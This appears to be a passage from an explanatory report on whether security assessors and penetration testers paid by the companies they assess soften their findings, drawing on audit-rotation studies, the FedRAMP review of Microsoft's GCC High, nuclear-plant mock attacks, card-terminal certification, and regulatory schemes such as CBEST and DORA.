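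Both studies found better accounts late in an auditor's time with a client. One attributes this to auditors no longer hoping to be rehired, which is an argument for rotation. The other attributes it to their knowledge of the client, which rotation loses. If knowledge were the whole explanation, the accounts should improve steadily from the start. But in a simple comparison of averages, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found no significant difference between the first and second terms. That slightly favours the rehiring explanation, although another of their tests is also consistent with steady improvement.

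Data in their paper also suggest that new auditors make more mistakes. Italy's stock market regulator suspended some audit partners between 1992 and 2004 on suspicion of breaking auditing standards. Auditors in their first three years with a client accounted for 58% of these suspensions, but for only 39% of the audits in the paper's sample.

The Dutch evidence is less favourable to outgoing auditors. de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, followed 114 companies from 2012 to 2016, when 74 of them changed audit firm, mostly in anticipation of a new law. In the years before an auditor left, the odds that a company would issue a profit warning or write down assets were about a third of those in other years, whereas stricter auditing should have raised them. The outgoing auditors may have lost interest, as the researchers suspect, but a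 profit warning often has nothing to do with the auditor, and the data contained only 48 cases. Most of the other signs of quality they examined had no relationship with rotation.

de Jong and colleagues also report a higher probability of errors in first-year audits. At least one company had used the change of firm to cut the scope of its audit to the legal minimum. A client that wants a narrower penetration test could do the same, since a new firm has no earlier scope to defend. Even so, about two-thirds of the people who answered the researchers' survey question, many of them auditors, thought a maximum term was desirable.

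South Korea required companies to rotate audit firms from 2006 to 2010. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found no significant change in audit quality at companies the rule forced to change firms. Audit fees and hours rose, even at companies that did not have to change. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality* (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017) found that longer relationships were generally associated with better audits, and concluded that the rule had not achieved its aim.

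A different Korean rule is closer to having a regulator assign the tester. The financial regulator can force companies to change auditors if it thinks they are likely to manipulate their accounts. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite Kim and Yi, who found less manipulation after these forced changes. But the regulator had chosen companies it suspected, and they may have behaved better simply because they knew it was watching.

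Spain, often listed among the countries that tried rotation, dropped its rule before the first companies had to change auditors. A study that found no difference in audit quality between the years with and without the rule therefore shows little about the effects of rotation.

### New firms and new partners in Europe

The European Union made audit firm rotation compulsory for listed companies, banks and insurers in a reform adopted in 2014. A firm can usually serve for up to ten years, but member states may extend the limit to 20 if the company holds a public tender or 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. The partner in charge must also change at least every seven years.

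Federsel used the reform to test whether new auditors take a "fresh look" at a company. Audit reports in Europe must describe the key audit matters, the issues the auditor considered most significant. In 6,103 yearly reports from 2018 to 2022, an average of 19% of these matters were new when the audit firm and partner stayed the same. The share was 18 percentage points higher with a new audit firm, but only three points higher with a new partner from the same firm. The result held for both compulsory and voluntary changes.

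The total number of matters hardly changed, because new firms dropped old topics about as often as they added new ones. Switching firms therefore changed what auditors concentrated on, but this doesn't show that they found more. Some of the difference may also be house style, since two firms can describe the same concern under different headings.

The evidence on partners is mixed. Federsel cites a study of Italy by Horton and colleagues, who found that changing the partner improved audit quality but changing the firm did not. The two results are compatible if a new firm looks in different places but needs time to understand what it finds.

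The United States requires audit partners to rotate but does not require companies to change audit firms. Its audit regulator asked for comments on compulsory firm rotation in 2011 and held hearings the next year. According to Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, American regulators then decided against it because they were worried about its costs relative to its benefits, and researchers had given them little evidence to counter that concern. Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015), in *The audit mandatory rotation rule*, reviewed the experience of several countries and found no proof that the benefits outweighed the costs. A review by ICAS, a Scottish professional body for accountants, called the evidence inconclusive, though it found some sign that rotation makes auditors look more independent.

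The costs are better documented. In a study quoted by the data company Audit Analytics, Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac found that audit costs and competition among the largest firms had both risen after the European reform.

### Should a company rotate its penetration testers?

All of these studies concern cars, factories, bonds or accounts. None compares the number of findings reported to a company before and after it changes penetration testers, and it is unclear whether anyone has made that comparison. Companies that buy penetration tests have to decide mostly from what they know about the work.

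A good reason to rotate testers is that new ones bring different methods. Testers have favourite tools and specialities, and a team that doesn't know how to find a certain kind of flaw will miss it every year. Suppose half of all testing firms can find a particular flaw in the payroll company's website. If the company keeps one firm for three years, there is a 50% chance that the firm misses the flaw every time. If it picks a different firm at random each year, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%.

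But a new team may miss what the old one found, much as new audit firms dropped old topics. If a flaw from last year's report is missing from this year's, the payroll company should check that somebody fixed it.

Rotation can also weaken the ties between tester and client. A testing firm on its last permitted job has no renewal to protect and knows that a competitor will soon examine the same system. This works only if the company sets the date in advance, because a company that may change testers whenever it likes can use rotation as an excuse to drop a strict firm. Even with a fixed date, the company chooses the replacement, as the plants in Gujarat did under their three-year limit.

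The main argument against rotation is that knowledge of the system is lost when the firm changes. If a yearly test lasts ten days and a new team spends two of them learning the system, the payroll company gets 24 days of real testing over three years from three different firms, compared with 28 from one firm that needs those two days only once. The difference matters most for finding flaws in how the business works. A tester may need to know how the company approves pay rises before noticing that an employee can approve their own.

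The company's staff also have to negotiate a contract with every new testing firm, check its background, create accounts for its testers and explain the system to them. Testing firms may discount the first year, as Italian auditors did, but a firm on a fixed price can recover the discount immediately by doing less work. Changing firms also makes results harder to compare between years, because firms rate severity differently.

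Each change of firm also spreads dangerous information. A full report explains how to break into the system, and some of the flaws it describes may still be unfixed when the next firm arrives. After five years with five firms, the payroll company has to trust the staff and archives of all five. It can require each firm to delete its files, but it can't easily confirm that the firm has.

Rotating staff within one testing firm avoids much of this. The new testers can read their colleagues' notes, and the findings stay in one archive. Short and colleagues recommend it for factory audits, where audits with a returning auditor recorded fewer violations. Rotation gives the testers less time to become friendly with the client's engineers, but the firm still wants next year's contract. People at the same firm also tend to share methods, which may be why changing the audit partner made so little difference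 in Federsel's data. The client should ask for a different lead tester, since a new junior under the same leader may follow the old plan.

Hiring two firms to test the same system in parallel gives the client two sets of methods. The client can also use the overlap between their findings to estimate roughly how much both missed. Hiring two firms costs about twice as much, or halves the time each gets, and it doubles the number of people who know the flaws. Outside readers would need to see both reports.

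The two firms could instead test in alternate years. After its first test, neither would have to learn the system from scratch, and each would know that the other would test it next. This would cost about as much as a single yearly test. However, the client could still punish a harsh report by replacing the firm that wrote it, unless it had committed to both firms for several years.

A company that changes firms can limit the loss of knowledge with a proper handover. European law requires an outgoing auditor to prepare a file for its successor. A penetration testing client could start by giving the new team the old diagrams, accounts and notes on how the system works, but hold back the old findings until the team has finished its own search. The new testers would then benefit from the old firm's knowledge without being steered by its findings. In the last day or two, they could go through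 the old findings and record which flaws the client had fixed, which they had found again and which they had missed.

If many companies changed testing firms on dates fixed in advance and kept such records, a researcher could compare them with companies whose change was not yet due. The timing of the change would then not depend on whether a company was disappointed with its last report or wanted an easier one.

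## Documented cases of security assessors paid by the assessed company

Individual cases can show what an assessor knew, what it wrote down and who put pressure on whom, but not how often assessors fail, because most cases become public only after a breach, a leak or an official inquiry. Suppose assessors soften 1% of their reports and a fifth of those cases become public. The public would then hear of two cases for every 1,000 reports. It would hear of the same number if assessors softened 20% of reports but only one case in a hundred became public. Accurate but unfavorable reports are even harder to count, since the client usually fixes the flaws and keeps the report private.

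In most of the documented cases, the assessed company or its industry chose and paid the assessor for work related to penetration testing, such as checks of cloud services, card terminals and nuclear plants. Few of the cases involve an ordinary penetration test.

### Microsoft's government cloud

ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published the fullest account in March 2026. It concerns GCC High, a group of Microsoft cloud services, including email, that US agencies and defence contractors use for sensitive data. The reporter used internal government records and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

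Since 2011, a small federal office, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), has vetted cloud products so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. The cloud company chooses an outside assessor from the firms FedRAMP has approved and pays it to check the product against federal standards. FedRAMP's reviewers then examine the results and decide whether to authorise the product. The assessor's job is broader than a penetration test, but the assessor depends on its client for business just as a penetration tester does.

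An agency can also review a product itself and start using it while FedRAMP is still deciding. The Justice Department did this with Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020. When the application reached FedRAMP that April, the reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft said drawing them for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers told it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that still didn't show where the data was encrypted and decrypted. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

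Coalfire did the first assessment of Microsoft's product for FedRAMP, and Kratos later replaced it. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately admitted to FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP knew that assessors might not want to upset the companies that paid them, so it encouraged them to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in an official report. A follow-up ProPublica article cites a former reviewer as saying that both firms recommended the product even though they could not fully vet it.

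Kratos disputes this and stands by its recommendation of GCC High. It says that Microsoft supplied every diagram the rules required and that Kratos would never approve a product it could not fully vet. It also objects to the term "backchanneling" for its talks with FedRAMP. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings and had always responded to requests from Kratos and FedRAMP. The claim that Kratos privately admitted to an incomplete view rests mainly on the former reviewer's account.

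FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, so it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

In the summer of 2023, the White House told FedRAMP that Chinese state hackers had stolen senior officials' emails from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised. That October, FedRAMP ended its review of GCC High. Its interim director, Brian Conrad, wrote that the staff had spent 480 hours and 18 technical sessions on the review but still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorisation.

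Microsoft's liaison, John Bergin, asked the Justice Department for support. At a meeting in December, Bergin argued that the department and the assessor had already reviewed GCC High and that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" their findings. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, had approved GCC High for the department's use and sided with Microsoft. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the job was unrelated to the decisions on GCC High.

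A new director reopened the review in 2024 with a new team. The team got through only two of GCC High's many services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks, largely because a refusal would have affected agencies already using it.

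Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation, never received the team's conclusions and has met the conditions. It blames the dispute over diagrams on the lack of a standard for drawing them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer written questions about GCC High. It said that paying assessors this way creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations, and that an assessor with a concern should state it formally in a finding. But FedRAMP would hardly have needed the back channel if assessors had felt free to write down their concerns. The GSA did not respond to questions about the back channel.

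### What a different assessor could have changed

The first problem was access to the diagrams. An assigned assessor would probably have struggled to get them too, since FedRAMP's own reviewers, whom Microsoft did not pay, asked for three years without getting them. A regulator can make access a condition of approval, but that only works if it is willing to refuse approval when the condition isn't met.

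Who paid the assessors probably mattered more to what they wrote. An assessor that cannot see enough of a system can say so in its report. If the former reviewer is right, two competing firms both chose to tell the regulator privately instead, as one would expect if they feared losing the client. They may also have believed that Microsoft had met the standard's literal requirements, even though they wanted to know more.

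People who worked with FedRAMP said the back channel brought out problems that the government might otherwise have missed. But an agency that read only the official assessment would not have learned of these problems. Microsoft could also cite the favourable assessment in arguing against the regulator, as Bergin did. Bergin later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP approved the auditors and then refused to accept their answers, "that's not a 'me' problem". Bergin had a point, because a regulator that approves assessors and then privately distrusts their reports leaves everyone else unsure what the reports are worth.

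A more independent assessor would not have solved the last problem. By late 2024, FedRAMP had a damning assessment from its own staff but still felt it could not reject the product, because its use had spread during the review. FedRAMP needed to refuse before agencies came to depend on it.

Microsoft used engineers in China, supervised by US staff, to help maintain government systems, including GCC High. The written security plan it gave the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers, and department officials learned of them from the press in 2025. Microsoft says it had told the department before 2020, and it has since ended the practice on government systems. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about the practice and opened an investigation. An assessor who compared the plan with how Microsoft ran the service might have caught the omission.

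FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The GSA says its role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Agencies often lack the staff to do a thorough review themselves, so they depend more on the assessors than they did in 2020. FedRAMP is also approving products faster. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that in November the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete FedRAMP's new, quicker process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one.

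### Guards who also supplied the attackers

At least once every three years, guards at each US nuclear power plant must fight off a mock attack while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) watch. In 2004 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half the country's nuclear plants, so it would often be testing its own guards. One NRC manager immediately wondered whether Wackenhut might attack its competitors' sites more aggressively than its own. A security firm would be in a similar position if it ran a company's defences and also sold it penetration tests of them.

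After members of Congress and the public complained, Wackenhut agreed to put its guards and mock attackers under different managers, recruit some attackers from other companies, and keep attackers out of drills at their home plants. About a third of the attackers came from other firms. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found these steps reasonable but voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. Nobody could guarantee that the two groups never exchanged plans. The investigators watched drills at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had leaked the scenario or lost on purpose.

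Auditors from GAO, the US government's audit office, also observed three inspections for a 2006 report. In one, somebody had failed to protect information about the planned attack, which may have helped the plant's guards perform better.

It is therefore well established that there was a conflict of interest at the plants, but not that any drill was rigged. The NRC's control of the test may have helped prevent rigging. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the attackers' plans, had contractors follow the attackers during the drill and made the final judgement on the result. In a typical penetration test, the client negotiates the scope and no outsider watches. An industry-paid attacker supervised as closely as those at the plants may be more trustworthy than an unsupervised tester with no ties to the client.

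The NRC had few other sources of mock attackers. The Department of Energy had offered to provide them, but would probably have hired them from Wackenhut Services, a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no power plants.

That subsidiary did guard Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, where inspectors established that someone had compromised a test. Computer simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four mock attacks in June 2003. The guards won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. It called the results "tainted", although both guards denied that this had affected their actions.

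The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at the wider Oak Ridge complex, which includes Y-12. Several said that guards had received advance details of mock attacks since the mid-1980s, under several contractors, and some described guards disabling the laser equipment that records hits. The inspectors found them credible but had no documents to confirm their accounts, and two Wackenhut employees denied any involvement. In 2012, after a real security breach at Y-12, an inspector found what looked like a copy of a security knowledge test in a guard official's patrol vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*.

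The immediate problem at Y-12 in 2003 was that the defenders saw information they should not have had. Wackenhut also had poor incentives, because it helped plan the tests of its own guards and the government considered its performance when setting its fee. The site's manager caught the problem only by comparing the real result with simulations. Someone reading a clean penetration test report seldom has an independent prediction of what the testers should have found.

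### Laboratories chosen by the manufacturer

Makers of security products often need a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating such products. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, contrast this standard with the American scheme it grew out of, in which the National Security Agency evaluated products itself. Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer picks and pays a licensed commercial laboratory, and a government body reads the laboratory's report and decides whether to grant the certificate. The government body can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that keeps doing poor work, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where this had happened. Laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business.

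Their main example is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers typed their card PINs. The standard required terminals to resist or detect attempts to tap the PIN. But a criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. The terminal also had a compartment at the back where the tapping device would fit. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

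The British banks' trade body, APACS, ran its own version of the Common Criteria scheme, in which a licensed laboratory evaluated a terminal but no government body checked the report. The i3300 was evaluated this way, and suppliers advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. APACS called such devices "evaluated" instead of "certified", a difference few shopkeepers would notice. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the i3300, and were refused a copy of the report.

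The flaw and the missing government check are well established, but the reason the laboratory passed the terminal is not. It may have lacked the skill to spot the attack, followed a narrow brief or been lenient with its customer. The report might have settled the question, so keeping it secret protected whoever was at fault. The secrecy also hurt bank customers, who had no part in choosing the laboratory. When they disputed card payments, banks cited the certification of the banks' systems as evidence against the customers, often without disclosing the reports.

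In a second example, the laboratory showed no sign of leniency. The IBM 4758 was a tamper-resistant device that stored banks' cryptographic keys, and it earned the highest rating under FIPS-140, an American standard for such devices. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not the IBM program that controlled how bank staff could use the keys. That program let an insider create two short keys, which took two days to crack in 2001, and join them into one long key that the device trusted. The insider could then use the long key to extract the bank's other keys. The laboratory may have done everything asked of it. The evaluation missed the attack because its scope was too narrow, and an independently assigned laboratory with the same instructions would have missed it too.

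### Accusations against Delve and Trustwave

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells software for passing security audits, of faking the audits' results. Delve's customers wanted SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor describes how well a company protects its customers' data, or certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleges in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and sent customers to audit firms that signed whatever they received.

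Delve denies this. It says it supplies standard templates, issues no reports and leaves the final opinion to independent auditors. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the accusations as unproven, but warns that if they are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on unsound reports.

If DeepDelver is right, the auditors skipped the work because of incentives, not because they lacked skill or access. The customers may have been victims who thought they were buying a real audit, or they may have been glad not to ask how it went so fast. Either way, a customer with a single report could not look for passages that auditors had copied from one company to the next, as someone with hundreds of the reports could.

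An earlier accusation was withdrawn within about a week. Hackers stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, and in March 2014 two banks sued both Target and the security company Trustwave. According to SC Magazine, the banks alleged "on information and belief", meaning not from first-hand knowledge, that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems in September 2013 and reported no vulnerabilities. Trustwave's chief executive published an open letter to customers on 29 March, and according to JD Supra, the company denied having done any such security work for Target. Both banks dropped their suits, which Larose (2014), in *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave*, attributes to an erroneous allegation against Trustwave. The case is therefore not evidence of a failed assessment.

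A second suit against Trustwave came from its own client, Affinity Gaming, a Las Vegas casino operator that had hired it in 2013 to investigate a theft of customers' card data. Trustwave said it had contained the breach. According to the complaint, as reported in PYMNTS's *Trustwave Sued For Breach Investigation ‘Failure’*, the accounting firm Ernst & Young found suspicious activity in 2014 from malware that Trustwave said it had dealt with. According to Law360's summary of the complaint, Affinity then hired another security company, Mandiant, which found the malware still in the system and Trustwave's work "woefully inadequate". Affinity also accused Trustwave of examining only a small part of its systems. Trustwave disputed the allegations, SecurityWeek reported.

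If Affinity's account is accurate, Trustwave failed through lack of skill or effort. A wish to please the client explains little, because a casino whose systems are still leaking card data gains nothing from false reassurance. Ernst & Young and Mandiant did tell Affinity that intruders were still active, but this is weak evidence that client-paid testers resist pressure, because Affinity needed to know and Mandiant was criticising a competitor's work. Coalfire and Kratos faced a harder test, since their client wanted a favourable result. According to the former reviewer, they reported the bad news only where the client would not see it.

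### Suing the assessor

The threat of a lawsuit can make an assessor more careful by raising L, the amount it loses if someone discovers a softened report. Affinity could sue Trustwave because it had hired the company and felt cheated. A client that pressed for a lenient report has no such grievance. Outside readers who relied on the report have more reason to sue, but they usually have no contract with the assessor, which makes suing harder. The banks in the Target case sued Trustwave as outsiders, but they withdrew before the court decided whether they had a valid claim.

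Affinity's suit also shows how hard such claims are to win. Silicon UK's *Casino Operator Sues IT Security Firm Over ‘Inadequate’ Breach Investigation* calls it one of the first against a firm that investigates breaches. *Casino Co. Slams Bid To Toss Suit Over Breach Investigation* (Salvatore, 2016) reports that months later Affinity was still fighting Trustwave's attempt to have its claims dismissed, and arguing that it had met the high standard for pleading fraud. A penetration tester, if sued, could also blame a short test or a narrow scope.

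In 2021 the US Justice Department announced that it would use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors that knowingly misrepresent their security. In December 2025 the department announced criminal charges against a former employee of the consultancy Accenture over a cloud platform that needed FedRAMP's approval. Prosecutors allege that the employee hid the platform's deficiencies from the assessors Accenture was paying and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. The employee has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, says it brought the matter to the government.

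If the charges are true, the assessors were deceived and lacked access to the evidence they needed. Prosecuting people who lie to assessors may improve the evidence assessors receive, but it gives assessors little reason to investigate further. A law against knowing misrepresentation also does not cover testers who are biased but believe their own findings. ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case against anyone involved in GCC High. The Justice Department, which had approved the product and pressed FedRAMP to do the same, would decide whether to bring one.

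Liability would be a stronger check if every report had to list what the assessor requested and what the client refused or failed to provide. A court could decide whether an assessor had ever received the encryption diagrams it claimed to have seen much more easily than it could decide whether a weakness deserved a medium or a high rating.

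## Rules under which regulators approve, rotate or assign testers

Lawsuits and prosecutions come only after a bad assessment, but a regulator can act beforehand by limiting which testers a company may hire, stopping it from rehiring the same ones, or choosing the testers itself. Financial regulators have written detailed rules of this kind because a cyberattack on a large bank can harm many people who had no say in how the bank tested its defences.

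The table lists five arrangements, starting with those that leave the client the most choice.

| Arrangement | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sees the full report | What can happen to a poor tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST tests of UK financial firms | Client, from an approved list | Client | Regulator names the services, client proposes the systems | Client; regulator gets it without technical details | Complaint to CREST, loss of approval |
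| Cyber audits of Indian stockbrokers | Client, from an approved list | Client | Rules set the minimum coverage | Client and stock exchange | Penalties under the terms of the list |
| Threat-led tests under EU law | Client, but the authority can refuse | Client | Client proposes, authority approves | Client and authority, which can ask for sensitive details to be left out | Refusal, if it fails to meet the requirements |
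| UK skilled-person review, when the regulator appoints | Regulator | Client | Regulator | Regulator | No further appointments |
| Red team of the US cyber agency CISA | Agency uses its own team | Government | Agency and client | Agency and client | A matter for the agency |

### Choosing from an approved list

Since 2014, British regulators have used CBEST, a scheme of threat-led penetration tests, on banks, insurers and the companies that run payment and trading systems. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a bank takes part when its regulator asks it to, which can happen after an incident, or when it volunteers and the regulator agrees.

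In a CBEST test, a bank invites bids, interviews the candidates, and hires one team to research likely attackers and another to carry out the attacks. Both teams must hold the Bank of England's accreditation and belong to CREST. The bank therefore picks and pays its own testers, but the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives the regulator a say in most of the later steps of the test.

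The regulator names the important services to test, such as payments. The bank then proposes the systems behind those services and explains its choice, and the two sides agree on what the testers will try to steal, alter or disrupt. An assessment takes nine to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks of penetration testing. This process makes it much harder for a bank to get a clean report by buying a short test of a few unimportant machines.

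The regulator can also demand every draft and the supporting information. A bank that thinks the draft report is inaccurate can tell the regulator before or during a review workshop. At the workshop, the testers explain how far they got and what they could have achieved with more time, which helps the regulator interpret a report with few findings.

If testers suspect that a bank has manipulated the process to look better, they must tell the regulator. The guide's examples include leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, warning the bank's defenders about the test, altering the final report and putting undue pressure on the testers. A testing firm that reports a client will probably lose that client, and other banks may hear about it. But keeping quiet is risky too, because the regulator follows the test closely and a firm that loses its accreditation loses all its CBEST work. In the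 earlier inequality, CBEST doesn't change V, the value of the client's future business, but it raises q, the chance of discovery, and L, the loss if it happens.

However, the report that reaches the regulator must leave out technical details such as server names and the commands the testers typed. This reduces the damage from a leak but makes it hard for the regulator to judge whether a severity rating is too low. The guide also does not provide for backchecks.

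The testers also send the draft report to the bank, which passes it on to the regulator, so the bank can argue with them before the regulator sees anything in writing. In a second document, the testers score how well the bank detected and responded to their attack, but the guide bars the bank from vetting those results before the regulator receives them. Applying the same rule to the main report would be an easy improvement.

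After the assessment, the testers meet the regulator for a debrief. The guide's table of responsibilities gives the bank no part in this meeting, although another annex lists it as an attendee. If the bank is absent, the testers can speak more freely, but, as with FedRAMP's back channel, criticism raised only there does not reach the report.

CBEST has no pass mark, so a bank gains nothing from getting a score just under a limit. It still has some reason to want a flattering report, because its supervisors use the results to judge its security and then monitor its fixes for six to 12 months or longer.

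India has a much longer list of approved firms. In January 2026, the government's Press Information Bureau reported that CERT-In, the national cyber agency, had approved 231 security auditors, whose work includes penetration tests. Under CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), auditors sign commercial contracts with the organisations they audit, which are expected to have a comprehensive audit at least once a year. Auditors must give each weakness a CVSS score and an EPSS score, a statistical model's estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit it. A client cannot negotiate a lower EPSS score, but EPSS covers only publicly catalogued flaws, so it does not help with flaws in a company's own software.

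The National Stock Exchange of India's *Cyber Security and Cyber Resilience Audit of Trading Members* (2025) also requires stockbrokers' audits to cover all critical systems and a quarter of the rest, and auditors to explain how they chose the sample. Larger brokers and those offering internet or automated trading must have an audit every six months. The broker's technology committee approves the report before the exchange receives it, which gives the broker another chance to ask for changes.

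### A supervisor that can refuse the tester

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial companies to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The European Central Bank oversees these tests at the euro area's most significant banks and explains how in its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). National authorities oversee most of the others.

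The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and closely follows TIBER-EU, an older European framework for such tests. The bank selects its testers and sends the authority evidence that they meet the requirements. If the authority decides that they don't, the bank may not sign a contract with them. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, insurance against misconduct and negligence, and five references from previous jobs.

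Under these requirements, the authority can refuse a tester for inexperience, but not on suspicion of leniency alone. The references may even favour lenient firms, since clients are more likely to recommend a firm that gave them an easy report.

The authority has more influence over the test itself. The bank proposes which critical functions to include, its board approves the proposal, and the authority then decides whether the scope is good enough. The authority must also approve both the research on likely attackers and the attack plan. The attack must follow at least three scenarios and last at least 12 weeks, and the testers report progress weekly to the bank and the authority's test managers.

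The testers give the bank their report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the bank must pass it to the authority without undue delay. The bank then writes a summary of the findings for the authority to approve. The authority has already read the testers' report, so it can catch a misleading summary more easily than a customer could after an ordinary penetration test.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) also bars testers with a conflict of interest, and the authority's test manager can object if the bank can't show that a conflict has ended. But the guidance defines a conflict as arising from services the firm sells or used to sell to the bank. This definition doesn't cover a testing firm that hopes to win the bank's yearly penetration tests, though that firm has a similar reason to please the bank. The Indian exchange's rule has the same gap,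 because it excludes auditors that have done any consulting for the broker in the past two years but allows those that hope to do some in the future.

### Rules on rotation

DORA does not require companies to change testing firms, but it limits how long they can rely on their own employees. According to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator (FMA), a company that uses internal testers must hire external ones for every third test, and the most significant banks must use external testers every time. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal.

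A company that tests every three years and uses external testers only as often as required would therefore be tested by an external team once every nine years. It could also hire the same external firm each time. DORA allows internal testers so that companies can use skills they already have, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. These testers need the supervisor's approval and must be free of conflicts of interest. Employees probably can't be entirely free of such conflicts, though a bank's own testers may also want to show their managers what needs fixing.

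The ECB's procurement guidance calls it "highly recommended" to change providers for every test. Its stated reason is that new testers bring a fresh outlook and different methods. The guidance doesn't mention the risk that testers go easy on clients who might rehire them.

A bank loses less by changing firms when tests are three years apart than when they are yearly, because much of what the old testers learned about it will be out of date by the next test. But rotation also removes less temptation, because a more distant contract is worth less to the tester. At the earlier discount factor of 0.9 a year, a tester values a £60,000 contract at £54,000 if it is a year away and at about £43,700 if it is three years away.

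India's stock exchange sets no limit on consecutive audits in its norms for selecting auditors, so a broker that needs an audit every six months could use the same firm ten times in five years. Another of the exchange's rules would make rotation safer, because it requires every auditor to check whether the broker has fixed the previous audit's findings and to label any that recur. A new firm would then have to check its predecessor's findings, including any it would have missed itself.

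### Testers the client does not choose

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, UK financial regulators can order a review of a company by a "skilled person", meaning an outside expert. They can tell the company to hire an expert they approve of, or appoint one themselves and recover the cost from the company. Only the second option is assignment, because the company then controls neither the choice of expert nor the instructions.

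Regulators' power to order skilled person reviews covers many subjects, from accounting records to money laundering controls, and could include security. Under CBEST, by contrast, the bank hires the testers. A skilled person may still want to please the company, because many of the firms that can do this work also sell consulting to banks. Comparing skilled persons' findings with those of ordinary penetration testers would also be misleading. Regulators often order these reviews because something already worries them, so the companies reviewed probably have more problems than average.

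A government can also remove the commercial relationship by using its own testers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a red team, a group that imitates real attackers, which tests federal agencies. It also tests operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, free of charge when they request it.

CISA sometimes publishes its team's findings without naming the organisation tested. In a July 2024 advisory, it described how the team broke into a federal agency through an unpatched server and how the agency failed to detect much of what the team did next. In another advisory that November, it reported that the team had entered a critical infrastructure organisation through a hidden access point that a different assessor had left after an earlier test.

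These reports are evidence that government testers are willing to write down embarrassing findings. They can't show whether CISA's team is stricter than commercial testers, because CISA chooses which cases to publish. Infrastructure operators also have to volunteer, so a company that expects a bad result doesn't have to ask for a test. A team that relies on invitations may also have reason to stay on good terms with the organisations it tests.

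Government teams are also limited by their size. The EU rules require at least three external testers and 12 weeks of attack. That is 36 weeks of work if all three work full time, not counting preparation and reporting. Suppose a government had 30 testers who could each spend 40 weeks a year on attacks. They could complete about 33 such tests a year, enough to test 100 companies once every three years. This might be enough for a country's largest banks or power companies, but not for every payroll company whose customers want a report.

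### What CBEST has found

British regulators publish a yearly summary of CBEST results. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026, covers 13 assessments in which the testers succeeded with 469 attack tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as staff keeping passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, help desks doing little to check who was asking for access, and monitoring systems too poorly tuned to catch an attack early.

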